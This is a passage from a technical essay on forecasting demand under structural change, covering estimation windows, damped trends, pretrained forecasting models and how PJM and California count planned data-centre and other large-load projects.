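The two positions are easier to reconcile with some arithmetic. Suppose that an event, such as the end of a subsidy for electric heating, gives the forecaster a date. There is a probability p that growth fell by 7.5 units a quarter on that date, and otherwise nothing changed. Leaving out a real change adds a squared bias in proportion to the square of the change. Including it adds variance in proportion to the square of its standard error, whether or not the change is real. The horizon multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Always including the change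 therefore gives a lower mean squared error than never including it when

p > 1/t²,

where t is the expected test statistic for a real change.

With the old trend estimated from 32 readings, t is 1.0 after two quarters, so the forecaster would have to be almost certain that growth had changed before including the change in the forecast. After four quarters a probability of 20% is enough, and after six quarters 8% is enough. Abdikhadir's advice is right for the first few months after a modest change but becomes harmful within about a year. In the inflation surge, t was about 8 after a single reading, so a probability below 2% would have justified including the change.

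The calculation assumes that the date of the change is known. A forecaster who searches many dates is more likely to pick a change that noise has exaggerated. Even with the right date, a slowdown that began four quarters ago passes a 1% test only if its estimated size is at least 34 units a year, which is more than its true size of 30. Every slowdown detected that early is therefore overestimated, and forecasts that use the estimate will tend to be too low. A forecaster who has no outside reason to expect a change should require stronger evidence or wait.

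*Robust Forecast Methods and Monitoring during Structural Change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) compares monitoring for recent breaks with simpler methods that always give recent data more weight. When monitoring detected a break, the forecast combined one estimated from the full sample with one estimated from the data after the break. In simulations and tests on many British and American economic series, no method was always best, but monitoring brought only small improvements, so Eklund and colleagues preferred the simpler methods. Their simulated breaks were level shifts. A change in slope causes larger forecast errors the longer it goes unnoticed, so monitoring may be worth more for long-range forecasts than they found.

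### How people react to forecast errors

Many planners adjust forecasts by judgement, and experiments suggest that they misjudge how much to adjust. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked people to forecast artificial demand series one period at a time. Each series combined temporary shocks, which last one period, with permanent shocks to the level. The best forecast adds a fraction α of the latest error, measured as actual minus forecast, to the previous forecast. If W is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by that of the temporary ones, the best fraction is

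α = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4/W)).

The right fraction is zero when there are no permanent shocks, because every error is then noise. It rises to 0.94 when the permanent shocks have four times the standard deviation of the temporary ones (W = 16).

Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated these two conditions online with students at two American universities.

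| Setting | Best fraction | Original experiment | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, no permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Unstable, large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

People overreacted in the stable setting and underreacted in the unstable one. After an error of 60 units, the original participants would have moved their forecast by about 23 units in the stable setting, where they should have ignored the error, and by 42 in the unstable setting, where they should have moved it by 57. The original experiment also found that these mistakes reduced accuracy more in stable settings.

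The finding is solid for this task, because the results at both universities matched the original. It applies less directly to trend changes. The participants were students, and the permanent shocks changed the level of demand rather than its growth rate. A planner who makes one forecast a year also gets far less practice at judging how stable a series is. Still, the result is a reason to set a rule in advance for reacting to errors, since an analyst can calculate roughly how much weight the latest error deserves.

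### Retraining when the data change

*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic responses to changes in the data at ING, a Dutch bank that forecasts its servers' processor and memory use two weeks ahead. The study compared the bank's practice of retraining each model monthly with retraining only when a detector found a change, using 16 series from eight machines over about nine months of 2023.

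The detector cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Accuracy was better than with monthly retraining in seven series, the same in one and worse in eight. Most of the differences were small, but the average error rose by 19.2% in one series, from a machine with short, sudden changes. After each alarm, the detector paused to collect new reference data, and it missed a large change during the pause. The retrained model had also seen too little of the new pattern to learn it.

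Halving the computing work for about the same accuracy is useful for server forecasts, but a demand planner has less to gain, because refitting one long-range model a year takes very little computing. The detector that Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues chose would also be poor at detecting a change in growth. It compares eight features of the data, including variance, autocorrelation and how often the series turns, but not the level or the slope. When it does find a change, the system retrains on all the available data. In a long demand series, that would leave most of the old growth rate in the forecast, as the straight-line fits to the running example showed.

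## Choosing which history to fit and how to extend the trend

A forecaster who suspects that growth has slowed has to decide how much of the history to fit, and then whether to extend the fitted growth rate unchanged for the whole horizon. Both decisions affect the forecast's bias.

### How many years to fit

In the running example, growth slowed two years before the forecast origin, so the last eight quarterly readings reflect only the new rate. A straight line fitted to them gives an unbiased slope with a standard error of 9.3 units a year, which grows to 46 units over five years. Adding the uncertainty in the line's height and the noise in the future reading brings the standard deviation of the forecast error to 58 units. Fitting the line to all 40 readings reduces that standard deviation to 17 units, but the forecast is then 173 units too high on average.

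The table shows what happens between these extremes. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. If growth hadn't slowed, the bias would be zero and the typical error would equal the standard deviation.

| Readings fitted | Bias at 5 years | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 8 quarters | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Last 10 quarters | 18 | 44 | 48 |
| Last 12 quarters | 45 | 36 | 58 |
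| Last 16 quarters | 90 | 28 | 94 |
| Last 24 quarters | 138 | 21 | 139 |
| All 40 quarters | 173 | 17 | 174 |

The best window includes two quarters from before the slowdown. Those readings are about 4 and 11 units below the new trend line extended backwards, less than the noise in a single reading, so they add little bias. But they make the window 25% longer, which cuts the standard error of the slope from 9.3 to 6.6 units a year. Once the window includes four old quarters, the added bias cancels the gain in precision.

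Old data help more when there are fewer new data. One year after the slowdown, a line fitted to the four new quarters has a typical error of 149 units when forecasting five years ahead, about the same as the bias from keeping the old growth rate. Adding two older quarters to the fit reduces the typical error to 94 units.

### When old data reduce the error

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that using only the data after a break is often not the most accurate choice. A simple case shows why. Suppose each yearly change in demand is the growth rate plus an independent surprise with variance σ², and growth fell by δ some years ago. The forecaster averages the v₂ yearly changes since then with v₁ older ones. The older changes make the estimate too high by δv₁/(v₁ + v₂), so

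mean squared error of the growth rate = δ²v₁²/(v₁ + v₂)² + σ²/(v₁ + v₂).

With no old data the error is σ²/v₂. Including the old changes is better when

δ²/σ² < 1/v₁ + 1/v₂.

The forecast horizon multiplies both sources of error by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice of how much history to use. Suppose growth fell by 30 units two years ago and the yearly surprises have a standard deviation of 40. The mean squared error of the estimated growth rate is then 800 using only the two yearly changes since the fall, 625 with two older changes added, and 736 with all eight older changes added. If the surprises have a standard deviation of 15, adding even one older change makes the estimate worse.

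Pesaran and Timmermann proved similar results for regression models. It is best to use more of the old data when the break is small, when few readings have arrived since the break, and when the data became noisier after it. If the old data were much noisier than the new, it may be best to discard them.

But a forecaster has to estimate the size and date of the break, and errors in those estimates can cancel the gain. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a method that balanced bias against variance usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. When a large break came 25 readings before the end of a series of 100, both methods used about 40 readings on average because they tended to date the break too early. This mistake did less damage than one might expect because some of the data from before the break were useful.

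They also tested a way of choosing the window without estimating a break at all.

1. Set aside the last quarter of the sample.
2. For each possible starting date, forecast every reading in that last quarter one step ahead, using only the data from the starting date up to the previous reading.
3. Choose the starting date with the smallest mean squared error, and use it for the real forecast.

This worked well for some breaks and reduced accuracy by only two or three per cent when there was no break. But it can't directly test five-year forecasts made after a change two years ago, because none of their outcomes are known yet. The forecaster has to choose the window by its short-range errors and hope it also suits the longer horizon. In the running example it does, since ten quarters is also the best window for forecasting one year ahead.

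*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a different rule, which compares a long window with a shorter one and rejects the long one if their estimates differ too much. In the running example, the 40-quarter and 8-quarter slopes differ by an average of 27 units a year, nearly three times the standard error of the 8-quarter slope. That difference would usually be enough to reject the full 40-quarter history. A year earlier, the comparison would have been far less clear.

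Recent simulations also support using the data to choose the window of history to fit. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) studied forecasts based on a few unobserved factors. When the model's coefficients changed, choosing the window from the data lowered the relative root mean squared error by at least 0.28 compared with using the full sample. When the coefficients didn't change, the method was nearly as accurate as using the full sample.

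Very short histories are risky for long-range forecasts, even without a break. *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) fitted the same kind of model to different amounts of data from one site. With six years of training data, the error over the following year was 0.4% of average demand. With one year of training data, the error over the following six years was 9.6%. The second forecast also covered a longer period, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the lack of data.

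### Weighting recent data and averaging windows

Exponential weighting reduces a reading's weight steadily with age, whereas a window gives each reading either full weight or none. If the weight halves every six months in the running example, the five-year forecast has a bias of 40 units and a standard deviation of 42, for a typical error of 58. That matches the error from fitting only the eight new quarters, but exponential weighting doesn't require the forecaster to know when growth changed.

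The best weights depend on how the trend changes. According to *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), when coefficients change often and by small amounts, the optimal weights look much like those of exponential smoothing. When changes are rare and large, it makes more sense to give every reading between two breaks the same weight. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) did this in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, with a separate weight for each interval, and reported smaller errors in simulations.

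Forecasters can also fit the same model to several windows and average the forecasts. In the running example, averaging over the last 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 quarters gives a bias of 112 units and a standard deviation of 23. If growth had never slowed, this average would be nearly as accurate as the full history. After the slowdown, its typical error is 114 units, about twice that of the eight-quarter window. Pesaran and Timmermann likewise found that, for forecasts one step ahead, averaging over windows did well after small breaks, which are hard to date, while methods that estimated the date of the break did better after large ones.

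In the running example, none of these methods does as well as the broken line with a known date, which has no bias and a standard deviation of about 41. (The earlier figure of 38 was for readings dated at the ends of the quarters.) The broken line is the better choice if the date is reasonably clear and demand didn't jump. Otherwise, I don't expect any one rule to be best in every case, and *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* concludes that no fully satisfactory procedure seems to be available.

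### Damping the trend

Even a perfect estimate of current growth may not hold for five or ten years. A damped trend allows for this by making each year's increment smaller than the last. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added damping to Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing that updates an estimated level S and growth rate T with each new reading. Their forecast for h periods ahead is

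S + T(φ + φ² + … + φʰ),

where φ is the damping parameter. With φ = 1 the trend is straight, and with φ = 0 it disappears. In between, the forecast levels off at S + Tφ/(1 − φ). Gardner recalled that the work began with forecasts for repair and maintenance parts that were too high, a problem that usually leads to excess stock.

Suppose that, on the date growth slowed, the forecaster in the running example damps the old growth of 50 units a year by a factor of 0.9 each year. The yearly increments are then 45, 40.5, 36.5, 32.8 and 29.5, which add up to 184 units, compared with 250 without damping. The table compares this with other ways of extending the same trend over five years.

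| Method | Growth added | Error if growth falls to 20 | Error if growth stays at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight trend | 250 | 150 | 0 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 184 | 84 | −66 |
| Average of straight trend and persistence | 125 | 25 | −125 |
| Persistence | 0 | −100 | −250 |

Damping reduces the overestimate by 66 units if growth falls at once, and creates a shortfall of 66 units if growth holds. If these are the only two possibilities, the damped forecast has the lower mean squared error when the probability of a slowdown is above 22%. At ten years the threshold is 34%, because the damped forecast falls 207 units short if growth holds.

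Damping lowers every forecast of a growing series, so it helps only when growth slows. If growth instead rose to 80 units a year, the damped forecast would be 216 units too low after five years, compared with 150 for the straight trend. For a utility that expects large new customers, forecasting too low could be the more expensive mistake.

The damping parameter also depends on the length of a period. A value of 0.9 per quarter damps the trend much more than 0.9 per year. At 0.9 per quarter, growth that starts from 12.5 units a quarter adds only 99 units in five years. The quarterly equivalent of 0.9 per year is about 0.974.

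Software usually chooses φ to minimise past one-step-ahead forecast errors. Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, interpret φ as a measure of how persistent the trend has been. After eight steady years in the running example, the fitted φ would be close to 1, so the software would extend the trend almost unchanged just before growth slowed. A forecaster who wants protection against a first slowdown has to choose φ by judgement or from how similar series have behaved.

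### Starting from the latest growth

Differenced models forecast changes in demand and add them to the latest level, so an old level shift does little harm. The forecaster still has to choose which changes to use. In the running example, averaging the changes from all ten years gives growth of 44 units a year and a five-year forecast that is 120 units too high, with a standard deviation of 28.

Using only the latest year's change, the fast-adapting method that Clements and Hendry studied, removes the bias because growth slowed two years ago. But noise in the two readings used to calculate that change gives the five-year forecast a standard deviation of 118 units, so its typical error is almost as large as that of the ten-year average. A method that recovers quickly in one-step forecasts can therefore be a poor choice for planning a power station, which requires forecasts years ahead. Using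 growth over the last two years, as Castle and colleagues did for UK productivity, reduces the standard deviation to 66 units.

### What the forecasting competitions found

The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis started, compare forecasting methods on large collections of real series. Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on the 1,001 series from the first competition. The table gives the average and median absolute percentage errors.

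| Steps ahead | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight trend, average | 8.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 24.8 |
| Damped trend, average | 8.3 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| Straight trend, median | 4.5 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Damped trend, median | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 11.9 |

Damping made little difference one or two steps ahead and helped more at longer horizons. Median errors with and without damping were about equal up to six steps ahead, which suggests that much of the gain over those steps came from avoiding very large errors.

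This evidence is weaker support for planners than it looks, because most of the forecasts cover short periods. A step is a month, a quarter or a year, depending on the series, and only the monthly series extend beyond eight steps, so the gains at 12 and 18 steps are for forecasts of a year and a year and a half. The forecasts for yearly series stop at six years. In a subset that included 20 yearly series, the fitted model damped the trend in only about a fifth of them, and its average accuracy across the 20 was about the same as the straight trend's.

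Damping every series also had drawbacks. FORSYS, a commercial system that did this, generally had the lowest median errors in the competition. But it made some extremely large errors, and its forecasts fell well below the data when a series had a strong trend.

The method's starting values mattered even more. The competition's own version of the straight-trend method had an average error of 48.3% at 18 steps ahead. Gardner and McKenzie cut this to 24.8% by taking the initial level and growth rate from a simple regression. Adding damping then reduced the error by much less.

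Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) report in *Forecasting*, a broad review of the field, that the most accurate entries in the M4 competition combined several methods. They note that combining works best when the methods differ enough that their errors don't move together. This limits the benefit of combining after a change in trend. If growth slows, methods that all extend the old growth rate will forecast too high, and so will their average. Including a persistence forecast or a trend fitted to a short window can help offset that error.

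Results on samples of M4 data also show that ignoring trends makes forecasts less accurate. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods using a scaled error, in which 1 is the average past error of repeating the value from the same season a year earlier. For quarterly series forecast up to two years ahead, repeating the last observed year gave an error of 1.60, while AutoETS, which automatically selects an exponential-smoothing model, gave 1.16. For monthly series forecast up to 18 months ahead, the errors were 1.26 and 0.95. AutoETS can include a trend, but it also adapts its level and seasonal pattern, so the trend accounts for only part of the gain.

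### Pretrained forecasting models

Some newer models learn from very large collections of series and then forecast an unfamiliar one without further training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three of them on GIFT-Eval, a widely used general benchmark, and each had lower errors than every statistical method listed. The review separately considers whether a test series was already in a model's training data. A planner should check this before trusting such a score.

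*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) tested how two small pretrained Chronos models handle trends, using 1,728 rolling-origin forecasts of 36 real series. The table shows average scaled errors for the half of the series with weaker trends and the half with stronger trends.

| Method | Weaker trends | Stronger trends |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last season | 1.13 | 1.74 |
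| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| Theta, which shrinks the trend | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.98 | 1.39 |

Chronos-Bolt had the lowest average error in both halves, but its lead over exponential smoothing was statistically significant only for weaker trends. Cherif then made 24-step forecasts of artificial series with known trends. On a straight trend, Chronos-Bolt's forecasts rose at 80% of the true rate, while those from exponential smoothing rose at close to the true rate. On a flattening trend, exponential smoothing's forecasts rose 34% too fast, and Chronos-Bolt's rose at less than half the true rate.

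The pretrained model therefore behaved much like a damped trend. If the 80% applied in the running example, the model would forecast growth of 40 units a year instead of 50. After five years the forecast would be 100 units too high if growth had fallen to 20, and 50 too low if it had stayed at 50. A planner might want the lower forecast, but it doesn't mean the model has detected a slowdown. Each of Cherif's artificial trends followed one rule throughout, so the test doesn't show how quickly Chronos would respond to a change in growth. Larger models may behave differently.

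Telling a model about a change may help. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) found that giving a pretrained model information about when a change occurred improved its forecasts of infectious disease and financial volatility without retraining. Neither application is close to a ten-year demand forecast, but a planner often knows the date of a new tariff or a factory closure.

*Position* (2026), a critique of general-purpose forecasting models, proposes measuring how many readings it takes after a break for a model's error to return to normal. This would be more useful to planners than an average score, but slow to apply at long horizons. The error of a five-year forecast is known only after five years, so planners would have to wait that long to confirm that a model had adapted, even if it adapted at once.

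### What to do with a past disruption

The pandemic left a few abnormal readings in most demand series, and a forecaster has to decide what to infer from them about future demand. Suppose demand had grown by 50 units a year for a decade but was 100 units below that trend in the last four quarters. The table shows the forecast error five years later if growth returns to 50 units a year.

| Treatment of the low year | Demand recovers fully | Recovers half | Never recovers |
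|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Accept the new level | −100 | −50 | 0 |
| Fit all the readings unadjusted | −64 | −14 | 36 |

If the data are left unadjusted, the low year reduces the fitted growth rate by 5.4 units a year, so the forecast falls further below the old path each year. At five years the forecast happens to look like a reasonable compromise, but after ten it is 91 units below the old path, even though the disruption did not change growth.

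A forecaster can also model the disruption as temporary, with the gap halving each year. The forecast is then 50 units below the old path after one year and 3 below after five. For a long-range plan, this is nearly the same as leaving out the disrupted year, so the important judgement is whether demand will recover at all. If demand is still 100 units low two years later, a full recovery is much less likely than it first seemed.

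Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, compared treating a change as temporary with treating it as lasting, using pandemic-era data from Airbnb, where Katz works. The temporary version estimated separate effects for the affected periods, which don't help forecast later ones. The lasting version assumed a gradual shift to a new long-term pattern and estimated the shift's size, timing and speed.

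The better treatment depended on whether the change lasted. The pandemic changed how far ahead customers booked, and that change persisted. For these lead times, ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 79.6% when the change was modeled as lasting and 66.1% when it was modeled as temporary, although the central forecasts were about equally accurate. The length of stays also changed, but partly changed back. For stay lengths, the temporary version's ranges were slightly closer to the 80% target, and its central forecasts were more accurate in the region with the strongest reversal. These series are shares of a total, so they show how the pandemic redistributed bookings, not how it affected overall demand.

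A disruption can also hide a change in growth. Abdikhadir's broken-line model places breaks in US economic output at the 2008 financial crisis and at the pandemic. Because the lines must meet, the model represents a sharp fall and rebound as changes in slope, and its forecast depends on the slope after the last break. If a planner measures growth from the bottom of a temporary fall, the recovery looks like a faster trend, as it does when US electricity use is measured from 2020.

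### How the position of a level shift matters

Sprangers and colleagues tested how three methods respond to a lasting jump. They generated 300 artificial monthly series of 144 readings, and a second version of each with a single level shift of three times the typical standard deviation. They repeated this five times. Each method forecast the last 18 months, and the table shows how much the shift added to its scaled error.

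| Position of the shift | Repeat the last season | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the origin | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months after | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

Without a shift, the errors were 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72, so a badly placed shift more than doubled the error of every method. NHITS is a neural network that used only the latest 18 months as input. Older shifts barely affected it, but a shift six months before the forecast origin raised its error slightly more than one six months after. AutoETS fits the whole history, and old shifts still raised its error slightly, but it had nearly adjusted to the new level within six months. No method had adjusted after one month.

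The experiment isolates the effect of the shift well because the series were otherwise identical, but it covers only changes in level. AutoETS can correct a level from a few new readings but needs much longer to estimate a new growth rate, so its quick recovery here is weak evidence of how it would handle a change in slope. The NHITS result also depends on the 18-month input, which a forecaster could lengthen.

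### Forecasts decades ahead

At longer horizons than these tests covered, the shape of the trend matters as much as its slope. In *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, Granger and Jeon (2007) expected trend curves, particularly straight lines and constant percentage growth, to dominate forecasts thirty years ahead. They also expected breaks at unknown dates, which would eventually make any fixed curve unsatisfactory. They therefore did not expect precise forecasts, and they took this uncertainty into account when judging whether simple methods could succeed.

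In the running example, demand of 1,000 that grows by 20 units a year reaches 1,100 after five years. At 2% a year it reaches 1,104, and the difference is well within the noise of a single reading. After thirty years the two forecasts are 1,600 and 1,811, and damping the 20-unit growth by a factor of 0.9 a year gives 1,172. These curves are hard to tell apart using past data, yet the highest forecast is more than 50% above the lowest.

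The trend is also unlikely to last that long. If changes in growth occur at random about ten times a century, the chance of no change is 61% over the next five years but only 5% over the next thirty. A planner who needs a figure that far ahead can extend two or three curves and compare how much the company would have to build under each.

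## Adding planned projects and economic assumptions

Planners sometimes know that demand is about to change before the change appears in the data. For example, a carmaker has announced a factory, a new law will restrict gas heating, or a developer has applied to connect a data centre. Past demand doesn't reflect these events, so the forecaster can't capture them by adjusting the estimation window or damping parameter and has to add them separately.

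### From a list of projects to a forecast

1. List every project large enough to matter, including closures.
2. Remove duplicates. A developer who intends to build one data centre may apply at three sites.
3. Multiply the capacity each customer requests by a usage rate, because many customers never draw all the power they reserve.
4. Multiply the result by the chance that the customer will complete the project.
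5. Delay the start if the customer's date is unrealistic.
6. Spread the increase over a build-up period.
7. Remove from the base trend the growth that came from similar projects in the past.

In the running example, demand is 1,000 units and growing by 20 a year. Suppose three customers have requested 300 units of capacity and all want to start within two years, but the forecaster expects them to start later.

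| Project | Capacity requested | Usage rate | Chance of completion | Expected demand | Start | Build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 50 | 80% | 90% | 36 | End of year 1 | 2 years |
| Data centre | 150 | 60% | 50% | 45 | End of year 3 | 5 years |
| Hydrogen plant | 100 | 80% | 25% | 20 | End of year 4 | 2 years |

If each project builds up evenly, the three add an expected 36 units after three years, 64 after five and 101 after ten. Using the customers' figures without adjustment would add 300 units by the end of year 2.

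The last step requires a breakdown of past growth. Suppose that new large customers added 10 units a year, closures subtracted 5, and everyone else added 15. The project list replaces the 10 units from new large customers, so the base trend should now grow by 15 minus 5, or 10 units a year.

| Forecast | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend alone | 1,060 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
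| Projects added correctly | 1,066 | 1,114 | 1,201 |
| Projects added to the full past trend | 1,096 | 1,164 | 1,301 |
| Projects added, closures left out | 1,081 | 1,139 | 1,251 |

Adding the projects to the full past trend counts new large customers twice, and the error grows by 10 units a year. Leaving out closures is a mistake that is harder to notice. If a forecaster removes all large customers from the history, then adds back only the announced openings, the forecast will be too high by another 5 units each year.

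At ten years, the correct forecast is almost the same as the past trend, despite the 300 units of requests, because large customers were already adding 10 units a year and the discounted list only continues that pace. A long project list is a reason to expect faster growth only if it implies more new demand than similar projects added in the past.

The list also includes few projects beyond year 10, because few customers apply that far ahead. If the forecaster adds nothing after year 10 and keeps the base trend at 10 units a year, the forecast for year 15 is 1,251, or 49 below the past trend. The forecaster should restore the usual growth from new large customers for the years the list doesn't cover.

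The same steps work for a law. A new efficiency standard reduces demand gradually, as people replace their appliances. If earlier standards slowed the past trend, subtracting the new standard's full saving could count some of it twice and make the forecast too low.

Removing overlap is difficult. In *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting*, Giraldez, Mandelman and colleagues (2025) point out that once a new customer connects, its electricity use becomes part of the metered history, where a forecaster can mistake it for general economic growth. In California, state forecasters found about 1,500 megawatts of double-counted data centres in one utility's list of new customers, according to slides on the California Energy Commission's *2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026).

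### PJM's rules

PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025) set different requirements for the large projects that local utilities submit for the grid operator's January 2026 forecast, depending on how soon a project would start.

| Expected start | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Within 3 years | A binding commitment by the customer to take service, or by the utility to build the connection |
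| 3 to 8 years | Evidence of progress, such as control of the site, or a discount for uncertainty. The default chance of completion is 50% |
| 8 years or more | Extrapolation allowed, with an explanation |

PJM (2026) also imposed a build-up period of at least 36 months, and assumed that customers would use 70% of their capacity unless a utility could support another figure. The American Public Power Association reports that requiring firm commitments reduced the large-load additions for the near term. Changes to large loads lowered the forecast summer peak by 0.7%, and economic changes lowered it by 0.5%, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026).

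PJM (2026) tightened the rules in a manual that took effect in June. A project now counts as "firm" if it has a financial commitment and a service, construction or long-term supply commitment. Only firm projects can affect the forecast for years covered by a capacity auction. Utilities must ask customers without a service or construction commitment whether they have applied elsewhere. If a customer doesn't answer, that counts towards treating the request as a duplicate. PJM also asks about load reductions of 50 megawatts or more, and checks with the supplier of its economic forecasts whether those forecasts already include a project.

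PJM may then compare the utility's total with an independent forecast. If the total is within that forecast's uncertainty range, PJM averages it with the forecast's central figure and, where available, a total that reflects state regulators' comments. If it is outside the range, PJM leaves it out of the average.

Suppose the independent forecast is 700 megawatts, with a range of 500 to 1,100, and the regulators' total is 800. With equal weights, the final figure is 833 if the utility submits 1,000, but only 750 if it submits 1,400, because a submission outside the range is excluded. Exaggerating beyond the range therefore backfires. Within the range, the utility can still raise the final figure by 1 megawatt for every 3 it adds to its submission.

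Strict rules can also make forecasts too low, because some projects without a firm commitment will open within three years. PJM plans to compare past submissions with actual load every spring and may use the results to adjust later submissions.

### California's rules

The California Energy Commission produces the demand forecast that the state's agencies use for planning. Its *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) describes how it forecasts demand from data centres. In December 2025, utilities had requests for about 23,300 megawatts for data centres, while the peak demand of the state's existing data centres was about 1,000 megawatts.

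The commission multiplies each request by a usage rate of 67%, then by a chance of completion that depends on the request's status. It makes a planning forecast for the whole electricity system and a higher one for local grids. The table gives expected demand in megawatts by 2040.

| Status | Requested | Chance, planning | Demand, planning | Chance, local | Demand, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
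| Signed agreement | 4,442 | 70% | 2,083 | 100% | 2,976 |
| Active application | 9,391 | 33% | 2,076 | 50% | 3,146 |
| Inquiry | 8,406 | 0% | 0 | 10% | 563 |
| Silicon Valley Power, all requests | 1,038 | 100% | 695 | 100% | 695 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 23,277 | | 4,855 | | 7,381 |

The planning forecast therefore includes about a fifth of the requested capacity. Silicon Valley Power, the utility for the city of Santa Clara, is an exception. It assumes a 100% chance that someone will use the capacity, even if a particular project fails, because new applicants usually replace those who withdraw.

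Projects without a signed agreement start in 2028 at the earliest. If a customer's own schedule is missing or unrealistic, the planning forecast assumes that load builds up evenly over seven years. The forecast flattens in the mid-2030s because it contains only projects already in the utilities' queues, the same problem as in the three-project example.

The assumed usage rate of 67% may be too high, since it is the upper end of what Silicon Valley Power has observed. Giraldez and colleagues report that customers in some regions use all the capacity they request, while in others they use less than 50%. If actual use were 50%, the forecast would be a third too high. Data centres built for artificial intelligence may also use power differently from existing ones.

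Estimates of a project's chance of completion depend heavily on judgement, and a small change in that judgement can move the forecast a long way. In the previous round, the California Energy Commission's *Data Center Forecast* (2025) gave no weight in its middle case to active applications at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest source of requests. Giving them a 33% chance adds about 800 megawatts, a sixth of the planning total. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, because the commission also changed how it grouped projects.

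### How many projects open on time

The best way to test these factors would be to track a list of proposed data centres until each had opened or been abandoned. Such records are scarce. Staff at the California Energy Commission's *IEPR Commissioner Workshop on Energy Demand Forecast Inputs and Assumptions* (2026) said they wanted to compile one.

They did present results for a broader group of new connections, including homes, shops, factories and vehicle chargers. The table shows the June 2026 status of projects that customers asked to connect in 2025, in megawatts of requested capacity.

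| Utility | Completed | Still under way | Cancelled | Not found in the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 70 | 1,540 | Not available | 290 |
| Southern California Edison | 77 | About 700 | 46 | Some |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 75 | 45 | 4 | 6 |

Only about 8% of the capacity had connected. Most of the rest was late rather than cancelled, though some of PG&E's missing projects are probably cancellations. The dates were the ones customers preferred, so a missed date does not always mean that construction was delayed. These figures are good evidence against using customers' dates in a forecast, but they are little help in estimating how many data centres will eventually open.

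Cancelled projects can add more error to a long forecast than delayed ones. Suppose a forecaster expects large projects to add 10 units every year. If every project opens two years late, the forecast is 20 units too high from the second year onwards. If customers instead cancel a fifth of the projects, the error is 4 units after two years, 20 after ten and 40 after twenty.

New connections also don't guarantee that total demand will grow. PG&E's electricity sales fell by 4.7% in 2025 and Southern California Edison's by 1.6%, although both connected new customers. Commission staff cautioned that it was too early to draw conclusions because most of the listed projects hadn't opened yet.

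### Income, population and prices

Many forecasters model demand using drivers such as economic growth, population or prices. These models can predict a change in trend that extrapolation would miss, but only if the forecasts of the drivers are good.

Suppose yearly growth in demand is

m + b(x − x̄) + u,

where m is average past growth in demand, x is growth in the driver, x̄ is its past average, b is the effect of the driver on demand, and u is noise unrelated to the driver. Extrapolating m gives a mean squared error of b² times the average of (x − x̄)², plus the variance of u. If the forecaster uses a driver forecast x̂ instead, the mean squared error is b² times the average of (x − x̂)², plus the same variance. The driver model is therefore more accurate only if the forecast of the driver is better than the driver's own past average.

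In the running example, suppose each percentage point of economic growth adds 20 units to yearly demand, and economic growth fell from 2.5% to 1%. Someone who predicted the fall would correctly forecast that demand would grow by 20 units a year. Using an official forecast of 2% economic growth would give 40 units a year, making the demand forecast for five years ahead 100 units too high. Using 2.5% would make it 150 units too high, the same error as extrapolation.

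The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) growth forecasts for two to five years ahead failed a similar test in up to half of countries. In those countries, a demand model would probably do better with recent average growth than with the IMF's forecasts.

Population is often easier to forecast because most of the people who will be adults in fifteen years are already alive, although migration can cause errors in the forecast for a single city. Fuel prices are much harder to forecast, and the EIA named oil prices as one of its main sources of error.

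The relationship between demand and its driver can also change, which accounted for about half of the error in EIA's 2006 projections of electricity growth. A driver model also cannot easily predict demand from a new type of customer. Power Magazine reports that PJM uses distribution companies' figures for data centres because economic relationships alone cannot capture their demand.

Combining driver models with project lists creates another risk of double counting, because an economic forecast may already include the jobs and output of a planned factory. California's forecasters said at the August workshop that they could not work out how many connection requests their economic forecast already covered.

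### Whether expert adjustments help

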